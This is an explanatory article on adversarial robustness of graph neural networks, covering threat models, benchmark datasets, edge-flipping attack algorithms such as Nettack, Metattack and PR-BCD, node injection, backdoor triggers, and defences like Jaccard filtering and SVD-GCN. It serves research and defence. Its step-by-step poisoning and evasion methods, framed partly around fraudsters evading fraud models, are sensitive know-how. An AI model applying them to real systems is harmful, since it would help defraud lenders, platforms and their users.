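# Adversarial robustness and interpretability of graph neural networks, and the software for testing both together

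## Graphs, graph neural networks and the terms of attack and explanation

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. Papers and their citations form a graph, as do the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node from its features and those of its neighbours, then uses the results to classify single nodes or whole graphs. Because this computation uses the neighbours, an attacker can sometimes change the prediction for a node by adding or removing a few edges, without altering the node itself. Researchers in adversarial robustness measure how easily this happens and look for ways to prevent it. Researchers in interpretability build explainers, which are methods that identify the edges, nodes or features behind a prediction. An explainer takes the same graph as input, so small changes to the graph can make its explanation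 wrong too.

Two matrices describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. If the nodes are papers, each row might record the words that occur in one paper. Adding an edge to an undirected graph changes two zeros in $A$ to ones, because the edge appears once in each direction.

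### Message passing and the graph convolutional network

Most GNNs repeat a single step, known as message passing. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) splits this step into two operations, in which each node aggregates its neighbours' vectors and then combines the aggregate with its own vector. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ edges of it. An attacker can therefore alter the prediction for a node from a distance. In a two-layer model, for example, adding an edge between two other nodes can change it.

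The model that most robustness experiments start from is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

In the formula, the weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ first turns each node's features into a shorter list of hidden values. Multiplication by $\hat{A}$ then mixes each node's values with those of its neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second weight matrix, $W^{(1)}$, produces one score per class, and $\hat{A}$ mixes these scores across neighbours. Finally, softmax turns each node's scores into probabilities that sum to one, with those for node $i$ in row $i$ of $Z$.

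$\hat{A}$ is a rescaled version of $A$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ makes every node a neighbour of itself, so its own features are combined with those of its other neighbours. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde{D}_{ii}$ is the degree of node $i$ (its number of neighbours in $A$) plus one. The rescaling gives an edge between $i$ and $j$ the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}$, which shrinks as either node gains neighbours. It also keeps repeated multiplication by $\hat{A}$ numerically stable.

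Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ by gradient descent until the probabilities fit the known labels, while $A$ and $X$ stay fixed. Once the model is trained, an attacker can hold the weights fixed and search over $A$ instead.

Three other architectures recur in the experiments.

- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours and places the node's own vector beside their aggregate instead of averaging it in.
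- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns to compute a weight for each neighbour from the features at both ends of the edge, where a GCN's weights follow from degrees alone.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu and colleagues, sums the neighbours' vectors where a GCN averages them, and passes the sum through a small multilayer network.

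### What the model predicts, and what it sees in training

In node classification, some nodes of a graph have labels and the model predicts the labels of the others. Kipf and Welling trained their model on graphs whose nodes were papers, with only 20 labelled papers per class. In graph classification, each graph has one label, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. A readout step merges all node vectors into one, for instance by summing them.

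Learning is transductive if the nodes to classify are in the training graph, with their features and edges but without their labels. It is inductive if the model must handle nodes or graphs that were absent from training. Veličković and colleagues tested GAT transductively on citation networks and inductively on 24 protein graphs, with 20 for training, two for validation and two for testing.

Averaging over neighbours helps most where the graph has homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared several models trained on the same data with the same procedure. On Cora, a citation network, a GCN classified 81.5% of test papers correctly. An ordinary neural network that used only the papers' words reached 58.2%, and a simple method that used only the citations reached 74.4%. On a graph of computer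 products from Amazon, the gap between the GCN and the ordinary network was wider, 82.6% against 44.9%. Much of a GNN's accuracy on such data comes from the edges, which is why false edges can do so much damage.

In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes do not tend to be alike. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives the example of fraudulent accounts that deliberately connect to legitimate ones for cover. Averaging over neighbours then blurs the signal the model needs, and a carelessly designed GNN can do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges.

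### A worked example

Suppose a target node has a score of 0.2 and two neighbours, $u$ and $v$, with scores of 1 and 0.6. A toy model averages the three scores and predicts class A if the mean is positive. The mean is $(0.2+1+0.6)/3 = 0.6$, so the model predicts A. If an attacker adds an edge between the target and a node $w$ with a score of −3, the mean becomes $(1.8-3)/4 = -0.3$, and the model no longer predicts A.

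If the target instead has 19 neighbours and the mean of all 20 scores is still 0.6, the scores sum to 12. Adding $w$ lowers the mean to $9/21 \approx 0.43$, so the prediction does not change. In general, if $n$ scores (including the target's own) have mean $m$, one new neighbour with score $s$ changes the mean to $(nm+s)/(n+1)$, which is negative only if $s < -nm$. The new neighbour's score must therefore be below −1.8 to make the mean negative in the small neighbourhood, and below −12 in the large one. An attacker who can add only nodes with the same score as $w$ needs four of them to lower the larger neighbourhood's mean to zero, the point at which the model stops predicting A.

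Deleting edges does not change the target's class. The mean is 0.4 without $u$, still 0.6 without $v$, and 0.2, the target's own value, without either. All three values give class A, so only an added edge can change the class.

The toy example leaves out the weight matrices and the second layer, but it is close to what a GCN layer does. Xu and colleagues write that layer as a mean over a node and its neighbours, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the mean differs from the original formula only in a minor normalisation constant. The constant matters a little to an attacker, because in the exact formula a planted neighbour with few links of its own weighs more than one with many. Summing, as GIN does, would not protect the toy node either, since a sum and a mean always have the same sign. The degree effect also appears in trained models, where Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial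 Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, found attacks less effective on high-degree nodes.

### The attacker's choices

Some people can benefit from adding fake edges to a graph. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how fraudsters can fake connections to customers with high credit to get past a credit scoring system's fraud model, and how spammers can create fake followers so that a recommender spreads their false news. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025) introduces two datasets, built from Amazon reviews, that imitate the damage fraudsters do in online shops.

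A threat model states what such an attacker can do, and robustness figures mean little without one. Timing comes first. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model is in use. A poisoning attack changes it before training, so that the model learns from the altered graph. Jin and colleagues put both into one problem. The attacker looks for a perturbed graph $\hat{G}$ that solves

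$$\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{u \in V_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_u,\, y_u\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

Here $V_t$ is the set of nodes under attack, $y_u$ is the class of node $u$, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is a loss that decreases as the model makes more errors, such as the negated training loss. The attack is evasion if $G'$ is the clean graph $G$, and poisoning if $G'$ is $\hat{G}$. Poisoning is harder because every candidate change to the graph also changes the weights that training produces. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that evasion matters most for inductive learning and poisoning for transductive learning. In transductive learning, the model classifies nodes in the same graph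 it was trained on, so an attacker who changes that graph also changes the training data.

An attack is local if the set $V_t$ holds a single node and global if it holds the whole test set. Jin and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it is aimed at a few chosen nodes and "untargeted" if it is aimed at all test nodes, though in graph classification they use "targeted" for an attack that forces a particular label. They also separate direct attacks, which edit the target's own edges or features, from influencer attacks, which can edit only other nodes.

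Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters, the graph and the labels. A grey-box attacker knows the training data and labels but not the parameters, and can train a surrogate for the target model. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor labels, but may still see the graph and query the model for its outputs. Few real fraudsters have white-box access, but researchers assume it to show how a model performs in the worst case. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

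The perturbation budget $\Delta$ limits the number of changes an attacker can make. For edges, Mujkanovic and colleagues write the limit as $\|\tilde{A}-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the perturbed adjacency matrix and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. The factor of 2 is needed because each undirected edge fills two entries. Some experiments fix $\Delta$ at a small number, such as one edge, while others scale it. For example, Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed global evasion attacks to change 5% of all edges, and local attacks to change as many edges as the target node has neighbours. Attackers may also change feature values or inject new nodes, but most work on defences concerns edges.

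The budget is a proxy for whether anyone would notice the changes, which is harder to define. A person can look at an altered image and judge whether it seems normal, but no such check exists for a graph with thousands of edges. Jin and colleagues count this among the difficulties peculiar to graphs. An edge count is exact, but five new links may be conspicuous on a quiet account and invisible on a busy one.

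### What counts as an explanation

An explainer commonly returns an edge mask, which gives each edge a score between 0 and 1 for its importance to a prediction. The highest-scoring edges, called the explanatory edges, form the explanation that a user sees. The number of edges to keep is chosen either directly or by setting a cut-off on the score.

"Importance" has more than one reasonable meaning. In the worked example, before the attack, $u$ contributes $1/3$ to the mean of 0.6 and $v$ contributes $0.6/3 = 0.2$, so both edges seem to matter. But deleting the edge to $v$ leaves the mean at 0.6, so by that measure the edge has no importance. Both measures rank $u$ first, so an explanation that keeps one edge would keep the edge to $u$. That explanation reproduces the prediction, since the target and $u$ alone also average 0.6. After the attack, the edge to $w$ stands out on both measures,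 because it contributes −0.75 to a mean of −0.3 and deleting it restores class A.

### The recurring datasets

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks, with documents as nodes, citations as edges and subject areas as classes. Shchur and colleagues introduced Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers as benchmarks. In these two graphs, nodes are products, edges link products that customers often buy together, features encode the words of reviews, and classes are product categories. The *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) includes OGB-arXiv, or ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network of computer science papers.

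| Dataset | Nodes, full graph | Nodes, largest connected part | Edges in that part | Average degree | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,485 | 5,069 | 4.1 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 7,487 | 119,043 | 31.8 | 745 | 8 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 13,381 | 245,778 | 36.7 | 767 | 10 |
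| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | 128 | 40 |

Some papers use the full graph and others only its largest connected part, and keeping only that part of CiteSeer discards more than a third of the nodes. Edge counts can be more misleading. The *Dataset Cheatsheet* for PyTorch Geometric, a GNN software library, lists 10,556 edges for Cora because the library stores each undirected edge twice, once per direction. A 5% budget computed from that figure without halving it permits twice as many changes as intended.

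In the worked example, the effect of a planted neighbour depends on the node's degree, which is why the table's degree column matters. One planted neighbour supplies 1/6 of the average at a Cora node with four neighbours, but only 1/34 at an Amazon Photo node with 32. Changing one edge is therefore a much stronger attack on the citation networks than on the product graphs.

MUTAG is a graph classification dataset of 188 molecules, divided into two classes by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. *A Structural Feature-Based Approach for Comprehensive Graph Classification* (2024) reports an average of 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds per molecule. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) lists 39.59 edges per molecule because it counts each bond in both directions. *MAGE* (2024), a paper on explanations, uses the name "Mutag" for a separate dataset, Mutagenicity, which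 has 4,337 molecules.

The choice of training and test nodes also affects results on the small citation networks. Shchur and colleagues found that GAT ranked first on Cora and CiteSeer with the standard split, but GCN ranked first on both with another random split of the same size. OGB-arXiv has a fixed split by date, according to Open Graph Benchmark's *Node Property Prediction* page. Models train on papers published up to 2017, are tuned on papers from 2018 and are tested on papers from 2019 onwards. This is closer to real use, where a model must classify papers published after its training.

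## How attacks choose which edges to change

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ be a loss that grows as the model gets worse. An attacker who can change at most $\Delta$ edges looks for the altered graph that maximizes this loss. In an evasion attack, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the search. In a poisoning attack, $\theta$ comes from training on the altered graph, so the search contains a second optimization problem and is called bilevel.

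An attacker can try every combination of edge changes only when the budget is tiny. The largest connected component of Cora has 2,485 nodes, so there are about 3.1 million pairs of nodes the attacker can link or unlink. There are about 4.8 trillion ways to change two pairs. For a budget of 5% of the edges, or 253 changes, the number of ways has more than 1,100 digits, and in a poisoning attack, testing each one requires training the model.

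Attackers of image classifiers avoid such a search by following the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel. An edge is either present or absent, so the gradient gives only an estimate of what changing it would do. In the earlier worked example, a target and its two neighbours had a mean score of 0.6, and adding node $w$ lowered it to −0.3. If the edge to $w$ could have any weight $a$ between 0 and 1, the mean would be $(1.8-3a)/(3+a)$, whose slope at $a=0$ is −1.2. Extending that slope to a full edge gives −0.6, which overstates the damage. For deleting the edge to $u$, the same method gives 0.47, which understates the damage because the true value is 0.4. The errors can be worse in trained models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) compared gradients with the real changes in loss and found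 that often even the signs disagreed.

Most of the standard solutions to this problem date from 2018–2021. They are still in use, and Ngo and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark largely from them.

### FGA: one edge per gradient

The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) relies on the gradient in spite of its errors, but changes only one edge before computing it again. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, presented it partly as a privacy tool, with which people could hide from network analysis by rewiring a few links. They first train a GCN on the clean graph. For a target node $t$, they take the cross-entropy loss $L_t$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. They then compute its derivative for every pair of nodes and average the two matrix entries that represent the same edge:

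$$\hat{g}_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ij}} + \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial A_{ji}}\right).$$

A positive gradient favours adding the edge and a negative one favours deleting it. FGA picks the node pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping impossible changes such as adding an edge that already exists. It adds or deletes that edge, recomputes all the gradients on the altered graph and repeats until the budget runs out. Recomputing them matters because every new neighbour reduces the weight of the others.

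FGA needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the millions of pairs without an edge. GradArgmax, another 2018 method, avoided this by storing only the existing edges. It therefore had no gradients for absent edges and could only delete edges, as Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*.

### Nettack: exact scores from a simpler model

Nettack, the attack that Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann introduced, does without gradients for edges. It attacks a surrogate simple enough that the true effect of each flip is cheap to compute. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step, which lets the two weight matrices merge into one, $W$. For a target $v_0$ that the model assigns to class $c_{\text{old}}$, Nettack maximises

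$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} \big[\hat{A}^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c} - \big[\hat{A}^2 X W\big]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}},$$

the score of the best other class minus that of the original class. The same difference with its sign reversed is the classification margin, and the surrogate changes its prediction once $\mathcal{L}_s$ is positive.

The product $XW$ does not depend on the edges, so Nettack only has to track the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$. Most of that row is zero because two layers reach only nodes within two steps of the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time after a flip. Nettack can therefore score every allowed flip exactly, apply the best one and repeat. It scores changes to binary features in the same way and applies whichever edge or feature change scores higher. The search is greedy, so it can miss two changes that work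 only together.

The search keeps the surrogate's weights fixed, which avoids the bilevel problem. Zügner and colleagues then trained a real GCN on the altered graph to test whether the attacks still worked, and direct attacks nearly always did.

They also argued that a small budget does not guarantee an unnoticeable attack. Nettack therefore rejects any flip that visibly distorts the degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits this law to the clean degrees, to the altered degrees and to both sets together, and compares the log-likelihoods $l$ of the fits:

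$$\Lambda = 2\big[l(\text{clean}) + l(\text{altered})\big] - 2\,l(\text{combined}).$$

$\Lambda$ is large when two separate laws fit much better than a shared one. Nettack accepts a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004, whereas an ordinary test at the 5% level would tolerate values up to 3.84. Nettack's threshold is so strict that 95% of pairs of samples that do follow a shared law would fail it.

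Under a second rule, which covers features, Nettack may add a word to a paper only if the word tends to occur with the words already there. Without this rule, the attack gave papers on neural networks the word "david", which no paper in that class had contained. Nettack does not check whether a new edge is plausible in this way, so it can link two papers on unrelated subjects as long as the graph's degree distribution stays close to the original.

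### Metattack: gradients through training

Nettack targets single nodes and does not consider how an altered edge would affect training. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, addressed both points with Metattack, which poisons a graph to lower accuracy across all the unlabelled nodes. Training by gradient descent is a chain of steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_t} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(A, X)\big),$$

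and each step involves $A$. The final weights $\theta_T$ are thus a function of the graph, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

An evasion attack uses only the first term of the gradient. The second term measures how changing an edge would change the weights learned in training. Metattack computes both terms by differentiating back through 100 training steps of a linearised GCN. It reverses the gradient's sign for existing edges, since those can only be removed, and uses the result to score each pair of nodes. It then adds or removes the edge between the highest-scoring pair for which the change passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node isolated. Before choosing the next edge, it retrains the linearised GCN from a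 random start.

The attacker does not know the test labels, so it cannot compute the loss on the test nodes. One variant, Meta-Train, raises the loss on the labelled nodes instead. Another, Meta-Self, predicts labels for the remaining nodes and raises the loss computed with those labels.

In one experiment, nearly all the damage from altering edges came from training on them. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, a citation network similar to Cora. A model trained and tested on the clean graph was 85% accurate. With the same weights, it was still 83% accurate on the poisoned graph. A model trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate, even when tested on the clean graph.

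The exact calculation requires storing the whole course of training and taking second derivatives. An approximation avoids both by adding up the ordinary gradients from each training step. Other researchers have since applied the method to new tasks. For instance, *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) applies it to models that predict missing edges.

### PGD: edges as probabilities

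A greedy attack builds each choice on the earlier ones, even when those were poor. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) adapted to graphs in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, adjusts all the candidate changes together. Each pair of nodes gets a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability of adding or removing the edge between them. Because these numbers can change by small amounts, the attack can use gradient steps.

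A step may move numbers outside the range 0 to 1 or raise their total above the budget $\Delta$. PGD then projects the numbers back, moving them to the nearest permitted point. Clipping each number to between 0 and 1 is enough if it brings the total within $\Delta$. Otherwise, PGD subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every number before clipping, choosing $\mu$ so that the clipped numbers sum to exactly $\Delta$. For example, if the budget is one edge and a step produces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, subtracting 0.25 and clipping gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which sum to 1.

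To produce a real graph at the end, PGD treats the numbers as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of flips and keeps the most damaging set within the budget. In the example, about 23% of draws include both candidate edges, and PGD discards them because they exceed the budget of one flip.

For poisoning, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the model's weights to resist the current perturbation and updating the perturbation against the new weights. Mujkanovic and colleagues' Meta-PGD attack instead combines PGD with Metattack's gradients, which are computed by differentiating through training.

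### PR-BCD: random blocks of edges

PGD keeps one number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, calculated that a full adjacency matrix for OGB-arXiv takes about 115 GB, against 23 MB for a list of its edges. Their answer was Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), which works on only $b$ pairs at a time:

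1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these pairs alone, then project the probabilities back to the budget as in PGD.
3. Keep the pairs whose probability is above zero and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half are above zero, drop the lowest so that half the block is free.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, refine the probabilities and draw the final edges.

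The budget limits the final attack to a few edges, so most node pairs can have a probability of zero and need no storage. Memory use depends on $b$, not on the number of possible edges.

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD on OGB-arXiv with blocks of one million pairs, replacing pairs in the block for 200 rounds and keeping it fixed for 50. The graph has about 14.3 billion pairs, so the attack examined at most 1.4% of them. It can still succeed because many different edges do similar harm, so an attacker doesn't need to find the best ones. However, Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds could make up for a small block. *Poisoning × Evasion*, a 2023 paper, extended PR-BCD to poisoning using the same approach as Meta-PGD.

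None of these searches is guaranteed to find the best attack, so a model that survives one may fail against another. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating edges as probabilities leads to solutions far from the best. Its method, EvA (Evolutionary Attack), uses a genetic algorithm instead. Each candidate is a list of node pairs to flip, and the algorithm repeatedly discards the weaker candidates and merges the stronger ones. It ranks them directly by the model's accuracy, so it needs neither gradients nor a substitute loss. On average, EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. To explain the difference, the preprint, *EvA* (2025), hypothesizes that PR-BCD gets stuck where no small adjustment helps.

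### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

Gradient attacks cannot use accuracy as their loss, because accuracy stays constant until a prediction flips and then jumps. Many used cross-entropy instead. This usually works for a single target, since lowering the probability of the true class far enough must change the prediction. In a global attack, however, one budget of edge changes has to cover thousands of nodes, and using cross-entropy as the loss causes the attack to use that budget on the wrong ones.

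An attack that maximizes average cross-entropy can favor changes that don't affect accuracy. In a two-class problem, a model that gives a node's true class a probability of 0.10 already misclassifies that node. Lowering the probability to 0.05 raises the cross-entropy by 0.69 and leaves accuracy unchanged. Lowering the probability for another node from 0.52 to 0.48 flips a correct prediction but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.08. The attack would choose the first change because it raises the loss almost nine times as much. Geisler and colleagues saw this happen on PubMed, where the attack used much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same.

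Margin losses instead use the gap between class scores. Let $m = \max_{c \ne c^*} z_c - z_{c^*}$, where $z_c$ is the model's score for class $c$ before softmax and $c^*$ is the true class, so $m$ is negative while the prediction is correct. The Carlini-Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on images, is $\min(m, 0)$. It gives no weight to misclassified nodes but equal weight to all correctly classified ones, so an attack can use its budget on nodes the model classifies confidently without changing any predictions.

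Geisler and colleagues tried two replacements for ordinary cross-entropy. The first, masked cross-entropy, counts only the nodes the model still classifies correctly. It lowered accuracy twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy in a greedy attack on PubMed, but hardly helped with PGD. Once a node crosses the decision boundary, it no longer contributes to the gradient, so the next projection may shrink the probabilities of the edges that moved it and return the node to its old class.

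The second replacement, $\tanh(m)$, avoids this problem. Its slope is 1 at the boundary and falls to 0.07 at a distance of 2 on either side, so the attack concentrates on nodes near the boundary but still pushes each one safely past it before moving to others.

The choice of loss matters less on small graphs with generous budgets. When Xu and colleagues attacked Cora using PGD with a 5% budget, the error rate was 28.0% with cross-entropy loss and 27.8% with a Carlini-Wagner loss. This agrees with Geisler and colleagues' account, in which the waste grows as the budget shrinks relative to the number of nodes.

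### SGA and GOttack: fewer candidates

An attack on one node can also save time by considering fewer edges. The Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA), from Li and colleagues, extracts a subgraph around the target, usually reaching two steps out, and flips the edges with the largest gradients there. Its surrogate is a linear GCN much like Nettack's. When the surrogate gives the true class a probability close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes, so SGA rescales the surrogate to restore the gradient. On PubMed, SGA ran up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks. However, it may miss the most harmful edge, which can lie outside the subgraph. Geisler and colleagues suspect that this is why PR-BCD was generally stronger in their comparison.

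*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) chooses candidate nodes by their position in the graph. It takes all connected groups of five nodes and distinguishes 73 positions, or orbits, that a node can occupy in them. Two nodes in a group share an orbit if a symmetry of the group swaps them, as with the two ends of a chain. Orbits 15 and 18 are end points of chain-like groups, three or four steps from another end. GOttack considers only nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18, about 23% of all nodes, and picks among them using Nettack's surrogate loss. The rationale is that these nodes lie on the periphery of the network, far from most targets, and under homophily distant nodes tend to belong to other classes.

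The idea came from observing earlier attacks. These nodes make up 24% of Cora, but Nettack's first change involved one of them in 77% of attacks. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the figures were 9% and 97.5%. Alom and colleagues describe this as a universal strategy, but on PubMed these nodes were 20% of the total and only 25% of first choices, and on BlogCatalog, a heterophilous network, they were 3.25% of the total and 2.5% of first choices. The pattern seems to depend on the graph, as one would expect from the homophily argument.

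### Injected nodes and backdoors

All these attacks rewire existing nodes, which in a social network means controlling real accounts. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes and chooses both their features and their links. In the worked example, the attacker could create a node with a score of −3 instead of having to find one. Alom and colleagues mention two such attacks. Sun and colleagues (2020) poisoned the training graph by injecting nodes, and decided how to place them using reinforcement learning, which learns a sequence of choices from their results. Zou and colleagues (2021) also injected nodes without changing existing links or features.

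A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that stays hidden until the attacker uses it. The attacker attaches a trigger, such as a small fixed pattern of nodes and edges, to some training examples and makes sure they carry a label the attacker has chosen. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Later, the attacker attaches the trigger to any node or graph they want the model to give that label. A model with a backdoor can remain accurate on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, whereas Metattack makes the model worse everywhere, which its owner would notice. Jin and colleagues note that backdoors work in both node and graph classification.

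### Why attacks link dissimilar nodes

Zügner and Günnemann found that 71.4% of Meta-Self's changes to Cora-ML added edges between nodes of different classes. Another 9.4% added edges within a class, 15.3% deleted edges within a class and 3.9% deleted edges between classes. Homophily explains this pattern. Linked nodes usually share a class, so adding a neighbour from another class provides misleading evidence about a node's class, and deleting one from the same class removes correct evidence.

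Attacks add more edges than they delete, partly because they have more additions to choose from. An average Cora node has about four edges an attacker could delete and nearly 2,500 nodes the attacker could link it to, so the most harmful addition will usually do more damage than the most harmful deletion. An addition can also bring in evidence as extreme as any in the graph, while a deletion can only remove support the node already has.

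*DeepInsight* (2021) reports that Nettack also tends to link its targets to nodes with few neighbours. The GCN formula helps explain this, because it gives a planted neighbour that had one link before the attack more than three times the weight of one that had 30. On Polblogs, which is dense and has few suitable low-degree nodes, Nettack instead tended to increase the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes.

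These tendencies only partly explain what makes an edge harmful. DICE, a simple baseline, uses the true label of every node to delete random edges within classes and add random edges between them. With 5% of the edges changed, it raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to only 18.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 24.5% without the test labels. Zügner and Günnemann also compared planted and original edges by path length, degree and centrality, and found no clear difference. A defender who removes every link between dissimilar nodes would therefore catch many planted edges, but would also delete genuine ones and miss some of the attack.

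Deleting an edge works better than adding one when a node's predicted class depends on one or two neighbours. Suppose a target has a score of −0.2 and neighbours with scores of 1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3, so the toy model predicts class A even though the target's own score is negative. Deleting the edge to the first neighbour lowers the mean to −0.05 and changes the prediction. Adding an edge would change it only if the new neighbour's score were below −0.9, so if the lowest score available is −0.5, no single addition succeeds. The case for linking dissimilar nodes is also weaker in heterophilous graphs, where a well-trained model may expect edges between classes and the attacker may do more harm by removing one.

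## How defences work

Most of the attacks above add edges between dissimilar nodes. A defender can try to remove those edges before training, build a model that gives them little weight, or train the model so that they do less harm. Nearly all of these methods rely on some difference between added edges and genuine ones, and an attacker who knows what that difference is can look for edges that don't show it.

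### Cleaning the graph

The simplest defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Nettack to attack one paper in Cora-ML, and a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified the paper with a confidence of 0.998. When training could also adjust the edge weights, the GCN classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most edges between dissimilar papers, which led Wu and colleagues to try deleting such edges outright.

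They measured similarity with the Jaccard coefficient. For nodes $u$ and $v$ with binary features, it is

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}},$$

where $M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features that only one of them has. Suppose one paper contains the words "graph", "node", "edge" and "attack", and another contains "graph", "node" and "protein". They share two of five distinct words, so $J = 0.4$. Jaccard filtering computes $J$ for every edge in the graph, deletes the edges at or below a threshold and passes the rest to an ordinary GCN. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at 0, which deletes only edges between papers with no words in common.

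In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three neighbours. It deleted the edge to a fairly similar paper ($J = 0.113$) and added edges to two papers that shared none of its words. The filter removed both added edges but could not restore the deleted one. Across 40 attacked papers in Cora-ML, filtering raised the share that the GCN classified correctly after Nettack from 2.5% to 60%. Filtering hardly changed accuracy on the clean graph, which went from 80.9% to 80.7%.

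Nettack did not account for the filter in that test, and an edge passes the filter if its two nodes share a single word. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for the filtered GCN, the edges they changed joined nodes of different classes as often as in attacks on an ordinary GCN. Sharing a word is therefore a poor sign that two nodes belong to the same class.

SVD-GCN ignores features and looks for irregularities in the pattern of edges. A singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number called its singular value. The largest values tend to belong to broad patterns such as communities. The defence is based on the observation, described in *GARNET* (2022), that Nettack and Metattack mostly enlarge the smallest singular values. SVD-GCN therefore keeps only the $r$ largest, rebuilds the matrix from them and passes it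 to a GCN.

A graph of two separate triangles, with each node counted as its own neighbour for simplicity, has an adjacency matrix with two singular values of 3, one for each triangle, and the rest zero. If an attacker links a node in one triangle to a node in the other, the non-zero values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Rebuilding the matrix from the two largest gives the planted edge a weight of 0.57, while the genuine edges keep weights of at least 0.96. The approximation also gives small weights to pairs of nodes that had no edge. On a graph the size of Cora, this turns about 10,000 non-zero entries into as many as six million.

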